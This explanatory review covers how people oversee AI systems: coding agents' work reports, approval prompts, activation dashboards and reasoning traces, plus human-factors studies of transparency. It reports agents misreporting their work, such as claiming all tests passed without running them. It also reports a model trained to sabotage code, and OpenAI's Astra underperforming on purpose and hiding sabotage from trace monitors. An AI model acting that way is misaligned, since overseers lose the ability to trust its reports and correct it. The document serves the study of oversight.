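Leaving out a search is less serious than claiming a test that never ran. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims. When their rules could not match a claim to the log, a language model judged whether the log supported it. By this measure, 35% of all claims lacked support. They then judged 99 of the model's cases by hand, without seeing its verdicts.

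| Judged by hand | Model said supported | Model said unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The verdicts agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6%. Two judges who gave the same numbers of each verdict at random would agree on about 45.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

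This is too low to treat the model as a reliable judge, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the 35%. They think the true figure is higher, because in most of the disagreements the model had wrongly accepted a claim. The hand-judged claims can't be used to estimate the true rate either, because the researchers chose them to include each kind of model verdict, not to represent all claims.

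The same model also matched about half of the claims to actions for the coverage figure. If it was too generous there as well, summaries covered less than 9.4% of the log.

One summary read "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the text of the test files and had not run them. According to another, the agent had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but the log showed it only inspecting existing work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could mark claims about results when the log contains no action that checked them. Beside "All tests pass", it could display "No test run found in this session". They have not tested this with developers, but such a note would be short, and developers would see it even if they didn't think to ask.

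*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studies cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent agreed that it was inaccurate or unsupported. In one case, the agent reported fixing a database set-up, but its code discarded every instruction meant to create the tables. This method finds clear examples but misses false claims that nobody questioned. The paper also cites *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports have become a larger share of the problems between developers and agents.

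### Better reports need not be longer

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, judged reports by whether a reader could answer questions from them. They drew 4,799 questions about failures, progress, risks and decisions from the records of 37 coding tasks. The readers were again language models, which received partial credit for incomplete answers.

| What the reader saw | Average length in characters | Score |
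|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions and all the agent's reports | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record, including reasoning text | Not given here | 92.7% |

Providing nearly four times as much text closed about half of the gap between the reports and the full record. The questions came from the record, so some were about details that a supervisor could safely ignore. But the gap was still 36 points on questions that two language models both rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions.

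In one task, the agent noticed that a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices under certain settings, but its reports did not mention this condition. More often, the reports mentioned a subject but gave too little detail to answer the question. Two people who checked a sample estimated that such cases accounted for 55% to 59% of the missing information.

Adding a brief mention of the subject to a report did not improve the scores, but adding evidence raised them by 19 points over a mention alone. That gain probably overstates the benefit, because Xu and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the evidence. They also tested reports rewritten from the full record at the same total length, which is a fairer guide for designers. These reports scored about eight points higher than the originals. Developers could get that improvement without reading more, although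 the experiment does not show how much a tired person would take in.

### Approval requests that people stop reading

An interface can also require the agent to ask for approval before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally did this every time it wrote a file or ran a shell command. Cat Wu, its head of product, told the software developer Simon Willison that in the early days she read each request "extremely carefully" and often refused.

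Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99%.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, each tester saw one approval request in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Of the 116 commands the check missed, testers refused six and approved 110. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

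These results supported a change that Anthropic wanted to make to its own product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. The experiment's figures don't cover safe commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

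Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. This suggests that people read them, although the figure doesn't measure how often users catch danger, since many of the rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted. A plan describes a whole piece of work, which the user can compare with what they asked for, while a shell command arrives in the middle of other work, usually after many harmless commands.

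The interface was designed to ask permission for nearly everything, which also led many users to turn the requests off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Auto mode goes back to prompting the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

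The language model that checks the agent receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the checker to a bad decision. A developer who reads only the closing summary, by contrast, sees the agent's account of its work but not its actions.

More recent changes affect what people can see when they step in. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), since 30 October users reviewing recently blocked actions cannot approve one that they can't read in full, even if the terminal window is just too short to show it all. A version from 3 November added a notice that appears when the automated check of a subagent's action gives no result. Previously, the main view showed nothing when this happened.

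### Instructions that Codex users cannot open

Claude Code hid the file names to make its screen easier to read, but users could still recover them. Since early June 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has encrypted the instructions that a main agent gives its subagents, so the session history contains an unreadable string in place of the task description. No display setting or log viewer can decrypt it.

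The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported that the encryption applied to two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, but not to the smallest, Luna. OpenAI had not explained the change when the article was published. It probably did not encrypt the instructions to make Codex easier to use, because it could have collapsed them without encrypting them. Some developers also reported that subagents failed to decrypt their tasks, which made Codex less usable.

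The Decoder discusses two possible reasons why OpenAI hides the instructions. OpenAI may want to stop competitors from training their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Or it may want to protect privacy, since its systems already encrypt some intermediate data to avoid storing it as plain text on its servers. Developers have asked OpenAI to keep a readable copy on the user's own computer. This would still keep plain text off the servers, but competitors could read the instructions. OpenAI's answer could therefore show which reason matters more.

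The instructions a main agent gives a subagent are a good place to catch a misunderstanding. Suppose a developer asks the main agent to remove unused test files, and it tells a subagent to delete the whole test folder. The subagent would be following its instructions correctly, so only comparing them with the developer's request would reveal the mistake. Anthropic gives a similar reason for running its automated check when one agent delegates to another. The main agent's instruction looks to the subagent like a message from the user, so any task appears to have the user's approval.

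Reasoning text has also become harder to see. In May 2026, developers pointed out that recent versions of Claude Code no longer displayed it as the agent worked (Tangermann, *Anthropic Customers Creeped Out by Its Newest Models*). Even the logs may contain little of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found separately recorded reasoning in only 11.5% of the sessions they studied. Its median length was 40 characters, which they think indicates summaries instead of the original text. Developers who used reasoning text to spot wrong assumptions have lost a useful clue, although the text may not match the process that produced the agent's actions.

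## Dashboards and reasoning traces for language models

A coding agent's log records what the agent wrote and did, but not the calculation that produced each word. A screen can show a two-input price formula in full, but a language model has billions of weights and computes its answer through arithmetic on long lists of numbers called activations. LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open model from Meta, represents each token of a conversation as 5,120 numbers and recalculates them at each of its layers, or stages of processing. A 1,000-token conversation therefore produces about five million numbers per layer.

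Nobody can supervise a chatbot by reading the raw numbers in its activations. Any readable display of them is a translation that may omit something or get it wrong. Even researchers' tools for analysing activations mostly produce circuit diagrams, lists or single values. *LatentQA* (2024) describes training a second language model to answer in ordinary sentences when asked about the first model's activations. These answers are easier to read, but the second model can make its own mistakes.

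### A proposal for instruments like a car's

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that chatbots need gauges, as cars and ovens do. They expected two kinds of gauge readings to matter in almost any system. The "user model" is what the system has inferred about the person, such as age or country. The "system model" is the system's representation of itself, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact.

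Portuguese speakers can already see part of the user model, because the language often requires a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed. In one conversation about clothing advice, ChatGPT used masculine forms until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. An English speaker asking for the same advice would have seen no sign of the assumption.

Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument "tentative and untested", and they thought some readings should stay off the screen. For example, a coding assistant might accurately estimate a developer's skill, but some developers would find that insulting. They wanted readings related to safety to stand out, like a low-fuel light. They also thought unstable readings could be useful. On a Tesla's screen, nearby cars sometimes appear to jump between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the car's picture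 of the road is imperfect.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a working version of the user model. It shows the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation, each with a percentage. The estimates start as "unknown". TalkTuner shows only the most likely category for each attribute unless the user opens the others.

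### How a linear probe produces a reading

Each estimate comes from a linear probe, a small separate model that works like the apartment-price formula but takes the activations as its inputs. For education, the process works as follows:

1. Language models play the part of users with some schooling, a high-school education or a college education. This produces 4,500 conversations with known labels.
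2. The researchers add an unfinished sentence to each conversation, in which the chatbot is about to state the user's education. They record the 5,120 activations at the last token.
3. A training program finds the weights that best separate the "college" conversations from the rest, then does the same for the other categories.
4. During a real conversation, the software applies these weights to the current activations and converts the total into a percentage.

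The function σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts any total s into a number between 0 and 1. The example below uses three invented activations instead of 5,120.

| Activation | Weight for "college" | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Total | | 1.1 |

Since σ(1.1) is about 0.75, the dashboard would show 75% for "college". The probe, not the chatbot, calculates this figure as an estimate of how closely the chatbot's activations resemble those from the role-played college graduates.

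The controls work in the other direction. When a user pins a category, the software shifts the activations towards it:

new activations = old activations + N × v

Here v is a direction taken from a probe's weights, and N sets the strength of the shift. Chen, Wu and colleagues set N to 8 in ten of the model's layers and repeated the shift until the answer was complete. For this purpose, they trained a second set of probes on activations from the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot responds.

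To test the controls, they asked 30 questions per attribute and generated two answers to each, with opposite settings such as high and low socioeconomic status. They then had GPT-4 match each answer to its setting.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes: correct category | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes: correct category | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
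| Reading probes: changed the answer as intended | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: changed the answer as intended | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes identified the category slightly better but were worse at changing the answers. The gaps in the last two rows are only one to four questions out of 30, but they are all in the same direction. The activity that best reveals an attribute may therefore not be the activity that most affects the answer, so high accuracy alone does not show that a gauge displays what determines the chatbot's answers.

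Changing a setting could have surprising effects. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After socioeconomic status was set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

### Nineteen people try the dashboard

Chen, Wu and colleagues recruited 19 people, 16 of them students or researchers and nine with doctorates. Each participant asked for advice on a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a friend's birthday party. They used the plain chatbot for one task, a read-only dashboard for another and the dashboard with controls for a third. The researchers collected questionnaires only after the plain chatbot and the dashboard with controls, so the ratings can't separate the effect of seeing the estimates from the effect of changing them.

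Participants were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot. On seven-point scales, they rated their wish to see the estimates at 6.1 and to use the controls at 6.0. But five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy.

After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

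Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had described them correctly. This is a doubtful basis for trust, because a correct guess at someone's age is little evidence that the flights in an itinerary exist. The controls gave participants better evidence, and nearly half found biased answers by changing a setting and comparing the results. When one man set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Such discoveries often, and rightly, lowered participants' trust.

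Seven participants said that the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and some had not known that the chatbot made inferences about them. These responses are evidence of how well participants felt they understood the chatbot, but the study did not measure whether they became better at predicting its answers.

One man noticed that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses. The dashboard had correctly shown the chatbot's mistaken assumption about him, which is what a user needs to see when the advice seems odd. This useful reading would count as an error in the 78% figure, which compares the dashboard's estimates with users' real characteristics.

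### Testing a reading against the chatbot's behaviour

TalkTuner was early work on a single model. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* still discussed such dashboards as a recent idea that might help people spot errors. Later that year, in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues distinguished what is true of a user from what a language model assumes about them.

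Researchers took real conversations with people who had stated their gender in a survey. To find out which gender the model had assumed, they added a final request for an imagined Wikipedia fact box or obituary of the user and noted the gender it gave. They then trained a decoder to read the assumption from the model's activations. The decoder matched the user's stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly, and matched the model's assumption 73% of the time.

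The 73% matters more for a dashboard of a chatbot's assumptions, and it means that more than a quarter of the readings are wrong. Choi and colleagues could apply this test to real conversations only for gender and only with the smaller of their two models, because the added requests biased the other results. They also found, as TalkTuner's probes had suggested, that what works for reading an attribute may not work for controlling it. Activations from one middle layer were often enough to read an attribute, but reliably changing the model's behaviour required all the layers.

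### A popular chart that did not improve prediction

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had 80 people write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half then saw a circular chart of the chatbot's predicted traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree). The others saw only definitions of the traits.

The predictions came from directions in the model's activations. To find the direction for empathy, the researchers averaged the activations from empathetic responses and subtracted the average of the activations from cold responses. They then measured how far the activations for a participant's instructions pointed in that direction.

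People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, p = .042), but the change in trust from before the conversation to after it did not differ significantly between the groups, which weakens the evidence for an effect on trust. They rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, but did not revise their instructions more often, produce chatbots with different traits or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour.

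The higher trust is warranted only if the chart is accurate. Karny and colleagues tested this with instructions that another language model had written to express a trait at levels from 1 to 5. The scores closely followed the intended levels for empathy and toxicity, but the level explained only 34% of the variation in scores for hallucination, the tendency to invent facts. The interface showed all the traits in the same style of chart, so users could not see that the hallucination score was much less reliable. The researchers also compared the scores with the wording of the instructions, not with what the chatbot later said.

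### Internal activity that can be put into words

A dashboard with fixed gauges can show only the attributes that its designers chose. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more open-ended method. For each word in the vocabulary of Anthropic's model Claude, the method finds the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to produce that word later. It can then list the words whose patterns are active at each layer.

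Some of these words never appear in the text. When the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list included "spider" before Claude answered "8". They then replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", and the answer changed to "6". This swap is stronger evidence than a matching word alone because it shows that the pattern contributed to the answer.

The same test shows the limits of such a display. Anthropic gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal activity. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An operator who saw "French" on a dashboard would have predicted some of these responses correctly but wrongly expected Claude to continue the passage in French.

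Anthropic estimates that these patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps. A word list may therefore be most useful for answers that depend on intermediate steps.

The words can also be ambiguous. "Fake" appeared when Claude read manipulated search results, when it processed a staged ethical test, and when a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code began its answer. The researchers knew the circumstances of each test, but an operator who saw only "fake" would not know whether to distrust the source, the situation or the model.

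### What a reasoning trace can leave out

A reasoning trace needs no probe, because the model writes it in ordinary language while working towards an answer. The trace is therefore the easiest display to read, and probably the easiest to mistake for the process that produces the answer. But it is also output, produced from the same activations as the answer, and it may not record the steps that led there. Chen, Wu and colleagues chose to read activations partly because earlier research had found that language models' explanations of their answers could be convincing but spurious.

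Anthropic's experiments show that clean-looking text is weak evidence about the activity behind it. When researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became active, but Claude wrote only the sentence. In the model trained to sabotage code, the patterns for "secretly" and "deliberately" were active at the start of responses whose text looked unremarkable. These experiments don't measure how often ordinary traces are unfaithful.

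A reasoning trace can be incomplete and still useful to a supervisor. If a model leaves most of its arithmetic out of the trace but writes that it will edit the test results to get a better score, a reader can catch the cheating. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the trace. Faithfulness is more demanding, because it requires the trace to match the process that produced the answer.

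### OpenAI's newest model became harder to monitor

By April 2026, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which was reassuring for anyone who relied on these traces. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra said that monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports that the measure of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the fall in monitorability "substantial" and saying it occurred at most output lengths.

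In some tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors. The model could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes concealed sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning.

These results do not mean that Astra misbehaves more. OpenAI says the model broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. However, some of that evidence may depend on monitors that read the trace, so it becomes less certain as the trace becomes less informative. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their chains of thought.

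Future model designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token, so more of its reasoning can happen outside the text. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra's own trace than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read any of the reasoning steps.

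### Raw traces, summaries and two kinds of test

A company can show the raw trace or a summary of it. A summary takes less time to read, but it is another step removed from the model's computation. It can omit the one sentence that reveals a mistake, and even a perfect summary repeats any errors in the trace. In a study by Xu and colleagues, language models acting as readers learned more from a coding agent's full record than from the terminal display. Language models do not get tired or skip paragraphs, so the result provides little evidence about what a person would notice.

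Researchers could compare raw and summarised traces by showing operators the same traces in one form or the other, including some that reveal an error, and measuring how many errors they catch and how long they take. This would test whether the display is easy to use, but not whether the trace faithfully describes how the model reached its answer, since operators could understand a false explanation perfectly well.

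Testing whether a display is faithful requires examining the model. Researchers can change something that affects the answer, such as a fact in the prompt or a pattern inside the model, and check whether the display changes to match. An education gauge that stays at "college" while the answers shift to suit a child fails this test, even if users like it.

Developers would need to repeat the faithfulness test for each new model, as the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra shows. Gauges that read activations may have the same problem. In *Dashboards for AI*, a later version of their proposal, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) ask whether a system could learn to fool the software that reads its internal state, but leave the question open.

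## Why extra detail helps in some settings and not in others

Even an accurate display may not change its operator's decisions, and the experiments described so far have produced conflicting results about when more detail improves those decisions. Several researchers have pooled such experiments to look for an overall answer.

### What the pooled evidence shows

In the five studies Bhaskara reviewed in 2017, showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more detail did not reliably improve it further. The first article in van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reviews 17 experiments. In these experiments, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents. The results varied with the task, the type of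 agent and how well the information fitted into the main display.

All three are narrative reviews, which describe the direction of the results but do not calculate an average effect. Sargent, Walter and Wickens carried out a much larger review in 2023, a meta-analysis of 81 studies. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it, along with the 2020 review and van de Merwe's, as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without taking them longer or increasing their workload.

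Rajabiyazdi (2023), however, concludes in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* that there is little evidence for transparency as a general principle. She found 46 eligible experiments and tried to compare only those that added the same number of types of information. In one analysis, described in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she pooled ten experiments and could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average.

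Transparency may still have an effect even though the average was inconclusive. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias or the quality of the studies, and ten experiments are too few to show where transparency helps. Eight of them required intermediate skill from participants, one required basic skill, and one required high skill.

A designer also needs to know how much the effect varies between systems. Rajabiyazdi's method allows for this with a prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new setting:

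prediction interval = average effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is about 2.3 for ten studies. Suppose the average benefit is 0.4 standard deviations, SE is 0.15 and τ is 0.4 (all invented). The 95% confidence interval for the average would be about 0.1 to 0.7, which is reliably above zero. But the prediction interval would run from −0.6 to 1.4, so the next display could still do moderate harm.

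A more recent meta-analysis, by Johnson (2025) in *Teaming With Technology*, found that adaptive automation, which moves tasks between people and agents as conditions change, reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. This result concerns who does the work rather than how much the operator can see.

### The cases side by side

The labels for time pressure in this table are approximate.

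| Setting | Operators | Time pressure | Detail added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT vehicle planning | Students | Moderate (2 minutes) | Reasons, projections, uncertainty | Most correct decisions with the fullest display |
| Australian vehicle task | Students | High (25 seconds) | Graphs of the adviser's calculations | Better judgement overall, but hardly more errors caught |
| Convoy, first experiment | Young adults | Low for the route decision | A reason, then the age of the report | The reason helped, but its age removed most of the benefit |
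| Nuclear plant devices | Licensed crews | Set by the plant | Activity of interlocks, controllers and similar devices | Better performance |
| Nuclear procedure automation | Licensed crews | Set by the plant | Dedicated displays of the agent's work | No benefit found |
| Ship collision avoidance | Navigators | Low | Decisions, reasoning, input | Better situation awareness, slower comprehension |
| Swarm of 800 drones | University participants | Moderate | Every drone instead of a group summary | Worse decisions |
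| Apartment prices | Laypeople | Low | Exact weights | No better estimates, and less correction of an obvious error in most tests |
| Chatbot design | Laypeople | Low | Chart of predicted traits | Popular, but no better prediction |

Neither the operator's expertise nor the time available explains well when extra detail helps. Students did well with more detail under time pressure, while laypeople with little time pressure gained nothing from seeing exact weights. Licensed crews benefited from extra detail in some cases but not in others.

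### Too much to read, or too hard to interpret

If limited attention is the problem, extra detail should raise workload or slow people down, and do the most harm when time is short. The slower navigators fit this explanation, but the many experiments that found no increase in workload do not, unless people ignored the extra detail.

Tatasciore and Loft tested time pressure by cutting the limit for each decision from 25 seconds to 12. People became less accurate and reported more workload. The fuller display still helped, but it did not prevent either effect. Time pressure may therefore limit how much people can do with a fuller display, but there was no sign that the display became a burden.

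The results of a 2015 experiment that Bhaskara describes are harder to explain by a lack of attention, because the operators' only task was to choose routes for a simulated infantry squad and its robot. They used less fuel when the display gave the agent's reasons than when it gave only basic information. When the display also predicted each route's fuel use, they used more fuel than with the reasons alone. They spent longer at each checkpoint with both fuller displays than with the basic one, although Bhaskara's overall summary describes response time as unaffected. Adding the predictions did not make them take longer, so extra reading time does not explain the higher fuel use. Battery use did not show the same pattern.

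Ambiguity may also explain the difference. If so, a fact should do harm when people do not know what to conclude from it, and help when it comes with a rule for using it. In the first convoy experiment, showing the age of a report did harm, which fits the first half of this prediction. The second convoy experiment found no significant harm from the same information, and neither experiment tested a version with a rule.

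Even details with a clear meaning do not always help. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An automated aid gave its confidence as a rating, a ratio such as 39:1 or a percentage, and none of these helped people use its advice better. A percentage has a clear meaning, but people cannot use it to work out which dots to check again. Graded alarms, with labels such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", have had better results. They may work because people can infer from each label what to do next.

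### Where the detail is and what it describes

Operators may also fail to use information because it is too far from the equipment or map it refers to. This is still a conjecture, based on the nuclear crews' dedicated displays.

Extra detail can help even when it is in a separate panel. In the Australian task, the graphs were beside the map, and people were still better overall at judging the advice. But to catch an omission, they had to compare the graphs with the map, so the distance between them could help explain why people caught hardly any more errors. An experimenter could test this by drawing the adviser's adjustments on the vehicles' paths without changing the information.

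Stronger evidence supports an explanation based on the level of abstraction, in which a display helps when it describes what the operator has to decide about, even if it shows less of the system. This fits the success of the group summary in the 800-drone experiment and of the ellipse in another swarm task.

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* cites a 2021 study by Wanner and colleagues in which physicians scored 55% with global explanations, which describe how a model works in general, and 81% to 87% with local explanations, which cover a single case. They also needed much less effort with the local explanations. The paper attributes the difference in scores to mental effort. Another possible cause is that a doctor deciding about one patient has more use for an explanation of that patient's result, and the comparison cannot separate the two. The price formula has the same limitation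 as a global explanation, because it describes apartments in general.

### When checking seems hardly worth the trouble

Operators may read an explanation only if they expect to gain something from it. Suppose a careful check catches half of an AI system's errors. Checking 100 cases would catch about 17 errors if the system is wrong in 35 of them, but only five if it is wrong in ten. If so, transparency should do least to prevent errors when the system is usually right.

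The 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues fits this prediction. More transparency helped people whose adviser gave accurate information in 65% of missions. Those whose adviser was accurate in 90% of missions were more likely to accept bad advice, and more transparency did not remove that difference.

Other evidence is less consistent. Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier swarm experiment with an adviser that was right 70% or 90% of the time. Transparency helped people use the advice better, and this effect did not depend on the adviser's reliability. Neither result shows how closely people read the explanations.

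A later experiment, reported in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), came closer to measuring this. In it, 142 students chose vehicles in 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. Two of the three groups also saw graphs of the system's calculations and had to judge after each choice whether the graphs were accurate. They judged the graphs less well when they had a recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people expect less benefit from examining information when they already have an answer.

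Claude Code testers refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many approval requests, which supports the same conclusion, but fatigue would produce the same decline. However, in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, where participants could check advice with a calculator, transparency itself reduced checking, apparently because people treated the display as a substitute.

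### A theory about the operator's sense of control

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* proposes that explanations can reduce autonomy, meaning a person's sense of control over their decisions. An explanation prompts people to question their own judgement, for instance because the AI considered factors they had missed. This questioning uses working memory, and when the load exceeds their capacity, they feel less in control and eventually disengage, even if the explanation is correct.

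The theory treats the sense of control, A, as a quantity that changes continuously:

dA = μ(I) × A dt + σ × A dW

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

Here, I is the amount of information, and μ(I) is the average rate at which control grows or shrinks. With no information, control recovers at the rate μ₀. The constants β and γ determine how fast information reduces control, and the squared term makes large amounts reduce it especially fast. The last term in the first equation, σ × A dW, adds random changes in attention.

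Suppose μ₀ is 0.02 per minute and β and γ are both 0.01 (invented values). Recovery and drain then balance when I = 1.

| Information I | μ(I) per minute | Average sense of control after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.0125 | 113% of its starting value |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | −0.04 | 67% |

A person disengages when control falls to a certain threshold, which is lower for people with more working memory. The theory therefore predicts that these people will stay engaged longer, and that heavier explanations will make everyone disengage sooner. It also predicts that average control will decline exponentially under heavy explanation, that the logarithms of people's control ratings will follow a normal distribution, and that differences between people will grow over time. The last prediction does not always follow from the equations, because if the drain is strong enough, everyone's control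 approaches zero and the differences eventually shrink.

So far, the theory's own support comes from simulations. In these, a display that adapts to the user's state does better than one that always shows the most or the least. But the model assumes from the start that decision quality rises and then falls as information increases:

quality = Q × I × exp(−bI²)

In this formula, Q and b are constants, and quality is highest at I = 1/√(2b) and falls beyond that point. A simulation built on it will therefore show lower quality at maximum transparency, whether or not people behave that way.

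The theory also assumes that more information means more mental load. But in Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 experiment, with 200 missions per person, workload was lower with the fuller display. That display may have stayed below the level at which control starts to decline, but this explanation makes the theory hard to refute unless the amount of information can be measured independently of its effects. The paper suggests a scale of detail from 1 to 5, but a 4 on one display may not represent the same amount of information as a 4 on another.

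If a loss of control were the main problem, letting people choose their own level of detail might help. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tried this in a vehicle task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and found that people who could choose were no more accurate than people with a fixed level. This counts mildly against the theory, though accuracy does not measure how much control people felt they had. A direct test would vary the amount of explanation and ask people to rate their sense of control every 30 seconds, one of the measures the paper recommends.

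### More detail is usually different detail

These explanations are hard to separate because a "more transparent" display usually adds several kinds of information at once, as the IMPACT and Australian displays did.

Until a 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, studies of transparency had always combined extra information with a recommendation. When the researchers separated the two, the extra information significantly improved people's choice of vehicle only if they also had a recommendation. Yet people examined the information more successfully without one. They may have spotted faults in the graphs but been unable to work out the right choice from what remained. Some of the benefit that earlier researchers credited to transparency may therefore have depended on the recommendation.

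Rajabiyazdi compared kinds of explanation in a task about maintaining a hydraulic system. A machine-learning model judged whether a part such as a pump or valve needed replacing. Twenty-four chemical engineering students saw the weights of the model's inputs, its decision rules or both. She found no evidence that presenting a rationale improved decisions, trust or workload. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit, but comparing the explanations separately and together is a good way to find out which matters.

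### Ratings and performance can disagree

In these studies, perceived usability is a poor guide to performance. The most useful displays in the second IMPACT experiment and the first convoy experiment got the lowest usability ratings, while the popular chart of chatbot traits did not improve people's predictions.

People's ratings of their own understanding can be misleading. Rajabiyazdi cites a 2019 study by Adhikari and colleagues in which people performed worse when they saw more of a model's rationale but said they understood it better.

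The two kinds of measure sometimes agree, as they did in the 2024 Australian experiment. But Tatasciore and colleagues note that, unlike this experiment, the vast majority of earlier ones did not find an effect on every outcome they measured.

Of the 46 experiments that Rajabiyazdi found, 38 measured trust but only 30 measured task performance. Anyone who averaged the trust results from those 38 experiments would learn little about whether operators made better decisions, because higher trust is not always an improvement.
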